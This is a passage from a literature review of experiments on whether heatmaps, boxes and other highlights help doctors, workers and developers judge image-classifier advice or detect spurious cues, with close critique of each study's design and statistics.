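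Highlights can look very effective in an experiment where the advice is never wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 doctors written findings and a diagnosis for each of eight chest X-rays, but could use only six of the X-rays in their analysis. About half the doctors were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that the diagnosis was based on.

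With arrows, the non-radiologists were about 5.7 points more accurate (p = 0.042). Radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, which wasn't statistically significant. One significant result and one non-significant one don't establish that arrows affect the two groups differently. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

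All the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. A doctor who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured the gain when the advice was right but not the loss when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues say they wanted to test an ideal case and that, with only eight X-rays, one piece of wrong advice might have made doctors distrust all of it. They also note that doctors often failed to reject wrong advice in their previous study, which used the same cases. Experiments by Prinster and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues, covered in a later section, test more directly how explanations affect doctors who get bad advice.

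At the other extreme, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), by the same research team, used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each looked at three examinations. For each examination, they said whether anything was abnormal, first without AI feedback, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

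| Average accuracy | Before AI feedback | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy where the AI was right, and accuracy fell slightly where the AI was wrong. The AI's diagnosis had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by about 13 points where it was right. Rainey and colleagues did not find the fall on the AI's mistakes statistically significant, but they did find a significant fall after the heatmap on abnormal examinations. Students' accuracy seemed to suffer most, falling from 63.3% to 50.7% on those examinations. Students also said more often than qualified radiographers that a heatmap had changed their mind (23.5% of the time compared with 14.3%).

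These participants had to interpret the heatmap before they knew the AI's diagnosis, which may be why it confused them. A bright patch on a wrist could mean that the AI had detected a fracture there, or only that it had checked that spot and found none. The conditions were also poor, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone. Nobody saw the diagnosis without first seeing the heatmap, so the study can't show whether the heatmap made people more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

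### A box and 12 planted mistakes

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a box instead of a heatmap. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. In fact, one of the researchers had chosen all the results and made 12 of them wrong, with eight false alarms and four cancers labelled as normal.

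The researchers also tested whether radiologists would follow an AI more closely if their disagreement with it went on record. In two of the AI sessions, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in one that the results would be deleted. In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

After the study, one radiologist turned out to have doubted the cover story, so the analysis covers five. These are their error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results:

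| | No AI | AI, kept on file | AI, deleted | AI with box, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 X-rays wrongly labelled "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-up scans (8 X-rays wrongly labelled "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The clearest result is that wrong AI results misled the radiologists. Without an AI, they almost never missed these four cancers, but with one they missed them between a fifth and a third of the time. The order of the sessions makes this more convincing, because the AI sessions came later, when any effect of practice should have made the radiologists better.

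Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the box reduced both kinds of error, since radiologists made fewer mistakes with it than in the other session where results stayed on file. For needless scans, the drop from 86.0% to 80.5% was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and the rate was also 80.5% when the results were deleted and no box was shown.

The reduction in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% was significant (p = 0.04), but boxes on those X-rays can't explain it. The researchers drew boxes only where the label was "Abnormal", and all four cancers were labeled "Normal".

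Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without a box. That is possible, but the box session always came last, so the study can't separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the earlier sessions. By then the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time. They may have remembered some of the images, become better at the task, or grown more sceptical after two sessions with AI programs that made mistakes. The researchers sensibly put the box session last so that the boxes couldn't reveal where a cancer was before a later session.

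The sample is also tiny. Five radiologists judging four cancers make 20 decisions per session, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is only two or three decisions. The 95% confidence interval for missed cancers with the box runs from 9.4% to 39.6%, which includes the 33.0% rate without it.

Even at face value, the result shows that the box reduced the harm from a wrong AI but did not eliminate it. Radiologists with the box still missed the four cancers far more often than they did without AI, and ordered needless scans for about four in five of the false alarms.

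### The second look

Reading order is an even bigger problem in Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists judged 912 lung CT images, first without a Grad-CAM map and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

This is a drop from mistakes on about 30 images per radiologist to about one. The heatmaps may not have caused it, because everyone saw them on their second reading. People usually read an image faster the second time, and they have another chance to notice something they missed. To separate the effect of practice from that of the heatmaps, the researchers could have asked some radiologists to read the images twice without heatmaps, or shown the heatmaps first for half of the images.

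The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw the AI's answer without a heatmap. A heatmap that highlights one spot can reveal that the AI has found a cancer, so the radiologists might have improved because they learned the AI's answer.

The AI was almost always right. On its test set of 912 images, it missed seven cancers and raised no false alarms. If the radiologists read these same images, as the matching number of images suggests, anyone who simply copied the AI would have been right 99.2% of the time. Seven mistakes are too few to show whether heatmaps help radiologists overrule a wrong AI, especially as all seven were missed cancers. The test images also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, so the seven mistakes might involve just one or two people. Nady and colleagues found that the maps failed to mark a lesion properly in about three to five cases, typically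 because it was very small or faint, but they don't report accuracy separately for these cases.

### What separates the good results from the bad ones

| Study | AI results that were wrong | Compared with | Effect of the highlight when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 2.5% | AI score alone | Workers overruled 10.5 points more |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 10% | AI score alone | Radiologists overruled 6.9 points fewer |
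| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 27% | AI suggestion alone | No significant difference in errors overall |
| Gaube and colleagues | 0% | Same advice without arrows | Not tested |
| Rainey and colleagues, 2025 | 43% | Same people before the heatmap | Accuracy fell 3.5 points |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 13% | Same people, AI without box | Fewer missed cancers, but on X-rays without a box |
| Nady and colleagues | Under 1% | Same people's first reading | Too few errors to tell |

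The studies disagree partly because they compare highlights with different things. In the eye study, for example, doctors who saw the AI's grades and heatmaps correctly graded 14 percentage points more of the diseased eyes than doctors working alone. The grades accounted for 9.4 points of that gain and the heatmaps added only 4.6, so a comparison only with doctors working alone could overstate the heatmaps' effect.

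How much heatmaps help also depends on how well people use the AI without them. Factory workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, with a balanced accuracy of 88.6% compared with 95.6%. With heatmaps, workers reached 96.3%. The heatmaps may have helped so much partly because the score alone was a poor way to show workers what was wrong with a board.

The share of wrong AI results matters too, as the break-even rule implies. If radiologists always responded to heatmaps as they did in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps would raise their overall accuracy by about 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The gain would be about 5 points with the mammogram study's suggestions, which were right 73% of the time, and less than 3 points with the AI that was right on 12 of 21 examinations. In all three cases, radiologists would overrule fewer of the AI's mistakes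 than they would without heatmaps. Mistakes can also follow a pattern, as in the deliberately biased models that Jabbour and colleagues gave to doctors, which the next section discusses.

The factory result is probably due mostly to the task itself. The heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one. A worker who looks at the marked spot can see whether a component is missing, and can often see whether the AI has reacted to dust or a change in the light, which Senoner and colleagues mention as common causes of errors. Knowing where to look is therefore almost enough to judge whether the AI is right. People evidently didn't need much knowledge to use the heatmaps either. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no special training, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they improved the experts'.

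Doctors still have to interpret a shadow marked on a chest X-ray or grade a lump marked on a mammogram, and a doctor who would misjudge the shadow without a heatmap may well misjudge it with one. This would explain why heatmaps helped in the factory but not on the AI's five wrong predictions in the radiologist experiment. However, none of these studies varied only how much interpretation the marked area needed. The factory and X-ray experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy and in what the heatmaps measured.

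Missed findings are especially hard for doctors to catch because, like the missed animals in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, they usually get little or no highlight. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the four cancers labelled "Normal" had no box in any session, just like healthy X-rays. A doctor who comes to rely on boxes could take the lack of one to mean there is nothing to find.

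## Do highlights reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue?

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. If all the wolves in a classifier's training photos stood in snow, it may learn to answer "wolf" whenever a photo shows snow. Snow is then a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it.

People who check answers one at a time can easily miss that a model relies on a spurious cue, because most of its answers are right. Suppose 95% of the wolves in a collection stand in snow and the classifier relies only on the snow. Someone who checks 20 of the wolf pictures has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. A heatmap could help a lot, since it could mark the snow even when the label is right. Müller found that heatmaps help people most consistently in detecting such biases. They don't always help, though, and people who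 notice that a heatmap marks an odd place often still don't reject the model.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the best-known test in *Why Should I Trust You?* They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

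They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with highlights from LIME, which hides parts of a picture to find which matter most for the answer, and answered the same questions again.

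Before seeing the highlights, 12 of the 27 students named the snow or background as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be chance, but the highlights may not explain all of it, because no group looked a second time without them. The flaw was also unusually easy to find, because the cue was large and visible, two of the ten pictures revealed it, and the students already knew about spurious correlations.

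*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a stronger version with online workers, about 240 in each of three experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw a heatmap with each picture they studied, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests.

The first experiment used huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background. It was wrong on half the pictures, so people who simply recognised the animals would have predicted its answers no better than chance. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. This table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three rounds:

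| Heatmap during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

A plain gradient map scores each pixel by how much the answer would change if that pixel changed, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves. The plain gradient map made no significant difference there, but it was one of the best for leaves. This is probably because Grad-CAM's coarse patches are good enough to mark a snowy background, but marking the veins and edges of a leaf requires a finer map.

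None of the six methods Colin and colleagues tested helped participants on the fox task. The researchers suggest that knowing where to look wasn't enough, because a heatmap on an ear doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its pointed tip or its broad base. To test this, they measured how similar the marked areas looked in each task's two classes, and found that heatmaps helped less when the areas looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison covers three tasks that also differed in other ways.

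### A tag in the corner

A highlight's location can be enough to reveal a spurious cue when the cue occupies a separate part of the image and is clearly irrelevant to the answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such a case by pasting a hospital's tag, "MGH", only onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then trained a model to sort hand X-rays by age group.

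A developer could find and confirm this flaw as follows:

1. Look at heatmaps for several X-rays that the model labelled "pre-puberty". If they keep marking the tag instead of the bones, the tag is a suspect.
2. Paste the tag onto X-rays that the model placed in other age groups.
3. Count how many of them switch to "pre-puberty".

Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the tag if its prediction switched for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%. The developer doesn't need to know about bones to see that a tag shouldn't affect a child's estimated age.

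Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because heatmaps often mark a tag that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from both kinds of model with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, 1 means that two images are identical, while unrelated photographs score below 0.005. These are the ranges for four heatmap methods:

| Images with a tag | Model relied on the tag | Model ignored the tag |
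|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

With dogs, the heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the model did not use it as when it did. A developer who trusted these maps would often wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag.

People had a similar problem with captions in an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. In some training sets the caption always matched the object, and in others it was often or always wrong. The researchers then removed the captions to see how much each classifier had relied on them.

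In one study, 50 online workers saw heatmaps for four pictures at a time and judged how important the object and the caption were to the classifier. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For pictures of cabs, the classifiers relied mainly on the cab, but workers who judged one of these classifiers thought the caption mattered more.

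The caption had its own place in the picture, so a separate location is not enough for a heatmap to reveal which cue a model relies on. The heatmap also has to show clearly which of two places matters more. This is harder to judge than whether a wolf classifier relies on the snow. The type of heatmap also made a difference, since whenever one of the two types that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested led people to the right answer, the other did not.

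Degrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on side markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

### Colour and texture on the object itself

The location of a highlight can't show whether a model relies on a spurious cue when that cue is part of the object. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap mostly marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the classifier used the colour of these features, their shape or both.

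Suppose the classifier had learned that any bird with a red patch on its head is a flicker. The heatmap would still mark the head, as it would for a classifier that had learned to recognise the species properly. A developer would see nothing wrong, even after checking more flickers, because the heatmaps would all mark sensible places. The developer would have to change the colour of the patch or test the classifier on other birds with red heads to find the flaw.

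Achtibat and colleagues address this by splitting the heatmap into separate maps for the features the model has learned, with example pictures of each feature. For the flicker, this showed that the most important feature was a dotted texture. In their user study, this approach had advantages over several ordinary heatmap methods, so the benefit depended on the kind of highlight. A later section covers these displays.

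Some cues have no clear location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which could affect the whole image. In their tests, they blurred the background of some images, and none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blur.

Heatmaps can also hide a cue in the background. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (Dreyer, 2023) reports that heatmaps for models that find and outline objects usually look much like the outline or box the model has drawn. Such a heatmap doesn't show when the model needed the surroundings to recognise the object.

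### Noticing a flaw without rejecting the model

A heatmap that reveals a flaw helps little if people still approve the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

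Across three types of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on a spurious cue. Most participants said that the flawed model's heatmaps weren't where they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants were less willing to recommend a model whose training data contained wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because of its answers rather than its heatmaps.

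Judging a model by its answers makes sense when many are visibly wrong, but it fails when a spurious cue leads to right answers. The study can't show how much the heatmaps helped, because every participant saw them.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did include a group without explanations. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious cues and left the others to find any problem themselves. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

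| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective because people did not clearly reject the flawed model. Clear rejection is a strict standard, and the heatmaps may have made people more cautious. People who saw them rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while unwarned people without explanations gave both a 4. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, since warned people without explanations rated the flawed model a point higher than the sound one.

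### Does it help to suspect the cue?

The warning did not change the median ratings of people who saw heatmaps. It seemed to help only people who saw scores for named concepts, which measure how strongly the model responds to something a person has chosen to test, such as a tag.

Suspicion probably still helps. A heatmap can mark a tag only if the picture has one, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for the label that goes with the tag. Developers who don't suspect the tag may never look at a heatmap of a tagged picture for that label.

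They are also unlikely to notice the flaw on pictures without a tag. On hand X-rays, heatmaps from the flawed and sound models looked different, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But someone inspecting one model has no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, but bases this on an automatic score rather than experiments with people.

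Automatic checks often have the same limitation. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 paper on medical images, notes that methods for detecting bias often look for a single type of bias that people must already know about.

Suspicion probably matters less when the cue is large and appears repeatedly. In Colin and colleagues' study, ordinary online workers who saw Grad-CAM maps were good at predicting the wolf classifier's answers after studying only a few pictures.

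### Seeing enough examples

Even developers with plenty of examples may look at the wrong ones. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine learning practitioners about an hour each to find flaws in a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had planted several spurious or incomplete cues. For example, the classifier relied on cactuses to recognise Gila woodpeckers, water to recognise hooded mergansers and the colour green to recognise monk parakeets.

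The practitioners could view heatmaps of single pictures and lists of the features the classifier used most across many pictures. On average, they found 3.5 flaws and suitable ways to fix them, and some found as many as seven. Three experienced practitioners found fewer than two, and the researchers left these three out of their charts.

The practitioners focused on the classifier's visible mistakes and usually didn't think to look for flaws behind right answers unless the researchers prompted them. This made some cues much easier to miss than others. Relying on the cactus caused errors because some woodpeckers in the test pictures had no cactus nearby, while relying on water caused none because the mergansers in the test pictures were also on water. Some practitioners found flaws behind right answers while investigating something else, and others noticed a surprising word, such as "water"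 or "branch", in the list of features.

Heatmaps also led some practitioners to wrong conclusions. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap marked on a correctly labelled bird must be a good feature. Others formed a theory from very few pictures and suggested the wrong fix. One became convinced that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species, then looked for pictures that confirmed this without checking which colours and species were affected.

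The lists of features could help with this problem because they showed how often the classifier used each feature, but they could also mislead people who picked an interesting feature that appeared in only a few pictures. They also sometimes left out details visible in the pictures. For example, the lists showed that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks, but only the picture showed that the lighting had made part of an American goldfinch look red, which was why the classifier mistook it for a pine grosbeak. Since everyone used the same tool, the study can't show how many flaws people would have found without heatmaps.

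Doctors usually see one patient at a time, which makes a pattern harder to notice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 American states. Participants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The study randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with highlights on the images and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

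Each participant judged nine cases. Six came with an AI prediction, and in three of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. A standard model with highlights raised their accuracy by 4.4 points, but some of that gain may have come from the prediction rather than the highlights. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding highlights did not significantly reduce that loss.

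University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights marked irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which was a warning sign. But a highlighted bone doesn't show that the model is using bone density as a sign of old age. Doctors would have to infer this from at most three biased cases.

This experiment also differed slightly from the others in this section because Jabbour and colleagues measured whether participants made the right diagnosis, not whether they noticed the bias. A doctor could become suspicious of the model and still not know what was wrong with the patient.

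### Spurious cues in vision-language models

These experiments used models that choose from a fixed set of labels or diagnoses. Vision-language models can also rely on spurious cues. *An Exploratory Study* (2026), which tested such models on urology images, notes that earlier research has found language models using irrelevant features of medical images.

The boxes that vision-language models draw are less likely than heatmaps to reveal reliance on a spurious cue. A model can answer "wolf" because of the snow and still draw its box around the animal, since it writes the coordinates as part of its answer. De Grandis and colleagues' tests on documents suggest that training a model to place its boxes better could even hide this reliance. The model might learn to box the wolf while still relying on the snow.

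Highlights can't reveal a cue that isn't in the image, such as memorised facts that lead a model to miscount the legs of a three-legged animal.

Since developers can test a suspected cue directly, by adding or removing it, highlights are mainly useful for suggesting which cues to test.

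## Why can a well-placed highlight make a wrong answer more convincing?

Highlights can expose a mistake when they mark something irrelevant, such as the snow behind a husky. But when a highlight marks a relevant area, people may be more willing to accept a wrong answer than they would be without the highlight. Researchers have suggested that this happens because people treat a relevant location as a sign that the answer is right, even though the highlight doesn't show how the model interpreted that area. They have also suggested that people may check less thoroughly or ignore the rest of the image.

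The first two explanations have the best support, but in an experiment with 85 clinicians and medical students, written explanations caused more over-reliance than heatmaps, and adding a heatmap to the text reduced that over-reliance. It is also unclear whether precise highlights persuade people more than vague ones, because an experiment that varied the precision of boxes changed the AI's stated confidence at the same time.

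### A right location with a wrong reading

A highlight in the right place can fit a wrong answer as well as a right one, as with the drink that a model mistook for orange juice. On a chest X-ray, hazy patches at the base of the lungs can be a sign of pneumonia (an infection) or atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), and a heatmap over the patches doesn't help a doctor tell the two apart.

Knowing where a highlight falls also helps little when an answer depends on how things are related. Müller describes one of her experiments, in which people classified scenes after seeing only the parts of a photograph that a heatmap marked. They found this easy when a single object defined the scene, but harder when the scene depended on relations between objects or on its overall appearance.

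This explains why a well-placed highlight may fail to warn people, but not why it would persuade them. If a highlight fits right and wrong answers equally well, it doesn't help people tell which is which, so they could ignore it and accept no more answers than before.

### Treating relevance as correctness

In Ray and colleagues' experiment, people took an attention map that highlighted the relevant part of a picture as a sign that the model had answered correctly.

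Whether this is a sensible inference depends on the model. Suppose a model places its highlight well for a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. A well-placed highlight then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*b*. In an invented example, a model is right 70% of the time and places its highlight well for 90% of its right answers:

| Wrong answers with a well-placed highlight | Chance that an answer is right, if its highlight is well placed |
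|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 72% |

In the first row, people who trust a well-placed highlight are relying on good evidence. In the last row, the highlight adds almost nothing to what they already knew, which is that the model was right 70% of the time.

Among real systems, CoExVQA is closer to the first row, and the model that De Grandis and colleagues trained to place its boxes better is closer to the last. Someone who learned from CoExVQA to trust good boxes would be badly misled by the other model. Better placement can therefore remove a useful warning if the answers don't improve as well.

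People don't always draw conclusions from where a highlight is placed, though. Chu and colleagues found that faulty maps made no significant difference to people's age guesses.

### Heatmaps and text on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how the quality of an explanation affects people when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. All had training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

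Participants judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the suggestion with a written explanation
- the suggestion with both

The same classifier made all the suggestions, though participants believed they were working with a different AI each time. The text came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, so it described the location and size of a finding as a colleague might. The researchers doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth to keep participants motivated.

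Three experienced radiologists had decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right, and had rated how correct each explanation was from 1 to 7. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to it, so a wrong suggestion could have a highly rated heatmap. The ratings measured whether an explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the classifier.

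Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gave four cases:

| Case | AI's suggestion | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Lower rated | The AI wrongly suggests atelectasis, and the poor explanation helps people notice |
| Confusing | Right | Lower rated | The AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but the poor explanation puts people off |
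| Misleading | Wrong | Higher rated | The AI wrongly suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the good explanation wins people over |
| Convincing | Right | Higher rated | The AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers analyzed right and wrong suggestions separately.

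When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with text explanations alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. In the misleading cases, text made people 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong finding than no explanation did. But text helped in the confusing cases, where people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

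Text made people more willing to accept a suggestion whether or not it was right, which looks like a change in acceptance bias. The quality of the text made less difference than the quality of a heatmap did.

The results suggest that highlights don't in general cause over-reliance, because text alone caused it and adding a heatmap reduced it. One likely reason is that people could check the text against the heatmap. When participants correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated heatmaps as more useful if radiologists had given those heatmaps lower scores, which suggests that poor heatmaps helped them notice mistakes.

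Heatmaps could still do harm. In the misleading and confusing cases together, people were 4.9 points less accurate with heatmaps than with no explanation. In the revealing and convincing cases, people with both kinds of explanation were 4.5 points more accurate than with heatmaps alone, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. (Another passage in the paper puts the last gain at 4.3 points.)

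The 4.9-point figure combines two opposite errors, only one of which is persuasion by a well-placed highlight. Some people may have accepted a wrong finding because its heatmap looked good, while others may have rejected a correct one because its heatmap looked bad.

Kayser and colleagues' statistical model predicts lower accuracy on wrong suggestions as the heatmap's rating rises. But the X-rays could partly explain this. A heatmap can mark signs relevant to pneumonia only if the X-ray contains something that resembles pneumonia, and such an X-ray is harder to judge with or without a heatmap.

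There are also statistical reasons for caution. Only about 24 of the 80 suggestions were wrong, so each condition had roughly 510 judgements of wrong suggestions. The radiologists who set the correct answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some differences were no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the gain from combining text and heatmaps in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant.

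### Less time spent checking

A highlight might also persuade people by making an answer quicker to check. In the Highlighted Chain of Thought experiment, students were faster with highlights but accepted more wrong answers. They may have checked the highlighted facts and skipped the rest.

Heatmaps seem to slow people down. Kayser and colleagues' participants averaged 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 seconds with a heatmap, 42.8 seconds with text and 43.1 seconds with both. They took about as long over good explanations as over bad ones. In a sonar-image experiment included in Müller's review, experts looking for underwater mines also took longer with heatmaps and were no more accurate. Unlike a highlighted phrase, which can save people from searching, a heatmap gives them something extra to interpret.

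A box is closer to a highlighted phrase. In 2022, researchers tested boxes on 220 physicians in the United States, using a simulated AI called ChestAId. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and most of the 220 were still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays from an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues.

The physicians first examined each X-ray without advice. When they were ready, they saw the AI's findings and diagnosis, a confidence score between 65% and 94%, and an explanation. For one group, the explanation was boxes around the areas that had supposedly informed the diagnosis, and for the other it was a second X-ray showing a typical example of the condition the AI had named. The physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice. Each physician received correct advice on six randomly chosen cases and wrong advice on the other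 two.

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with example images. When it was wrong, they were slightly less accurate with boxes, but the difference was not significant. Taken at face value, these figures mean boxes are the better choice if the AI is right more than about 25% of the time.

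The result for wrong advice is very uncertain, because it is based on 191 diagnoses with boxes and 238 with example images. If we treat each diagnosis as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 percentage points worse with boxes to about 6 points better. The result also varied a lot between X-rays. Physicians did worse with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and better on the other four. When the AI mistook a dislocated joint at the collarbone for a thickened patch on the lining of the lung, three of 23 physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with nine of 30 with example images. When it mistook a broken rib for a lung nodule, six of 27 were right with boxes, compared with two of 31 with example images.

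The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI. They scored how closely each physician's final diagnosis matched the advice, then divided that score by the seconds the physician had spent considering it. Physicians agreed with boxed advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that boxes encourage people to rely on advice without verifying it.

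That may be true, but the measure can't establish it. Most physicians followed the advice in both groups, so anything that made an explanation quicker to read would raise the score. A box on an X-ray is quicker to read than a second X-ray that physicians have to compare with the first. So boxes could score higher even if physicians accepted the same share of wrong advice.

No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment can show that boxes and example images had different effects, but not whether boxes made physicians more or less likely to accept advice than no explanation would have. For example, when the advice was right, boxes might have had no effect on accuracy, and the example images might have lowered it by raising unnecessary doubts.

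### Ignoring the rest of the image

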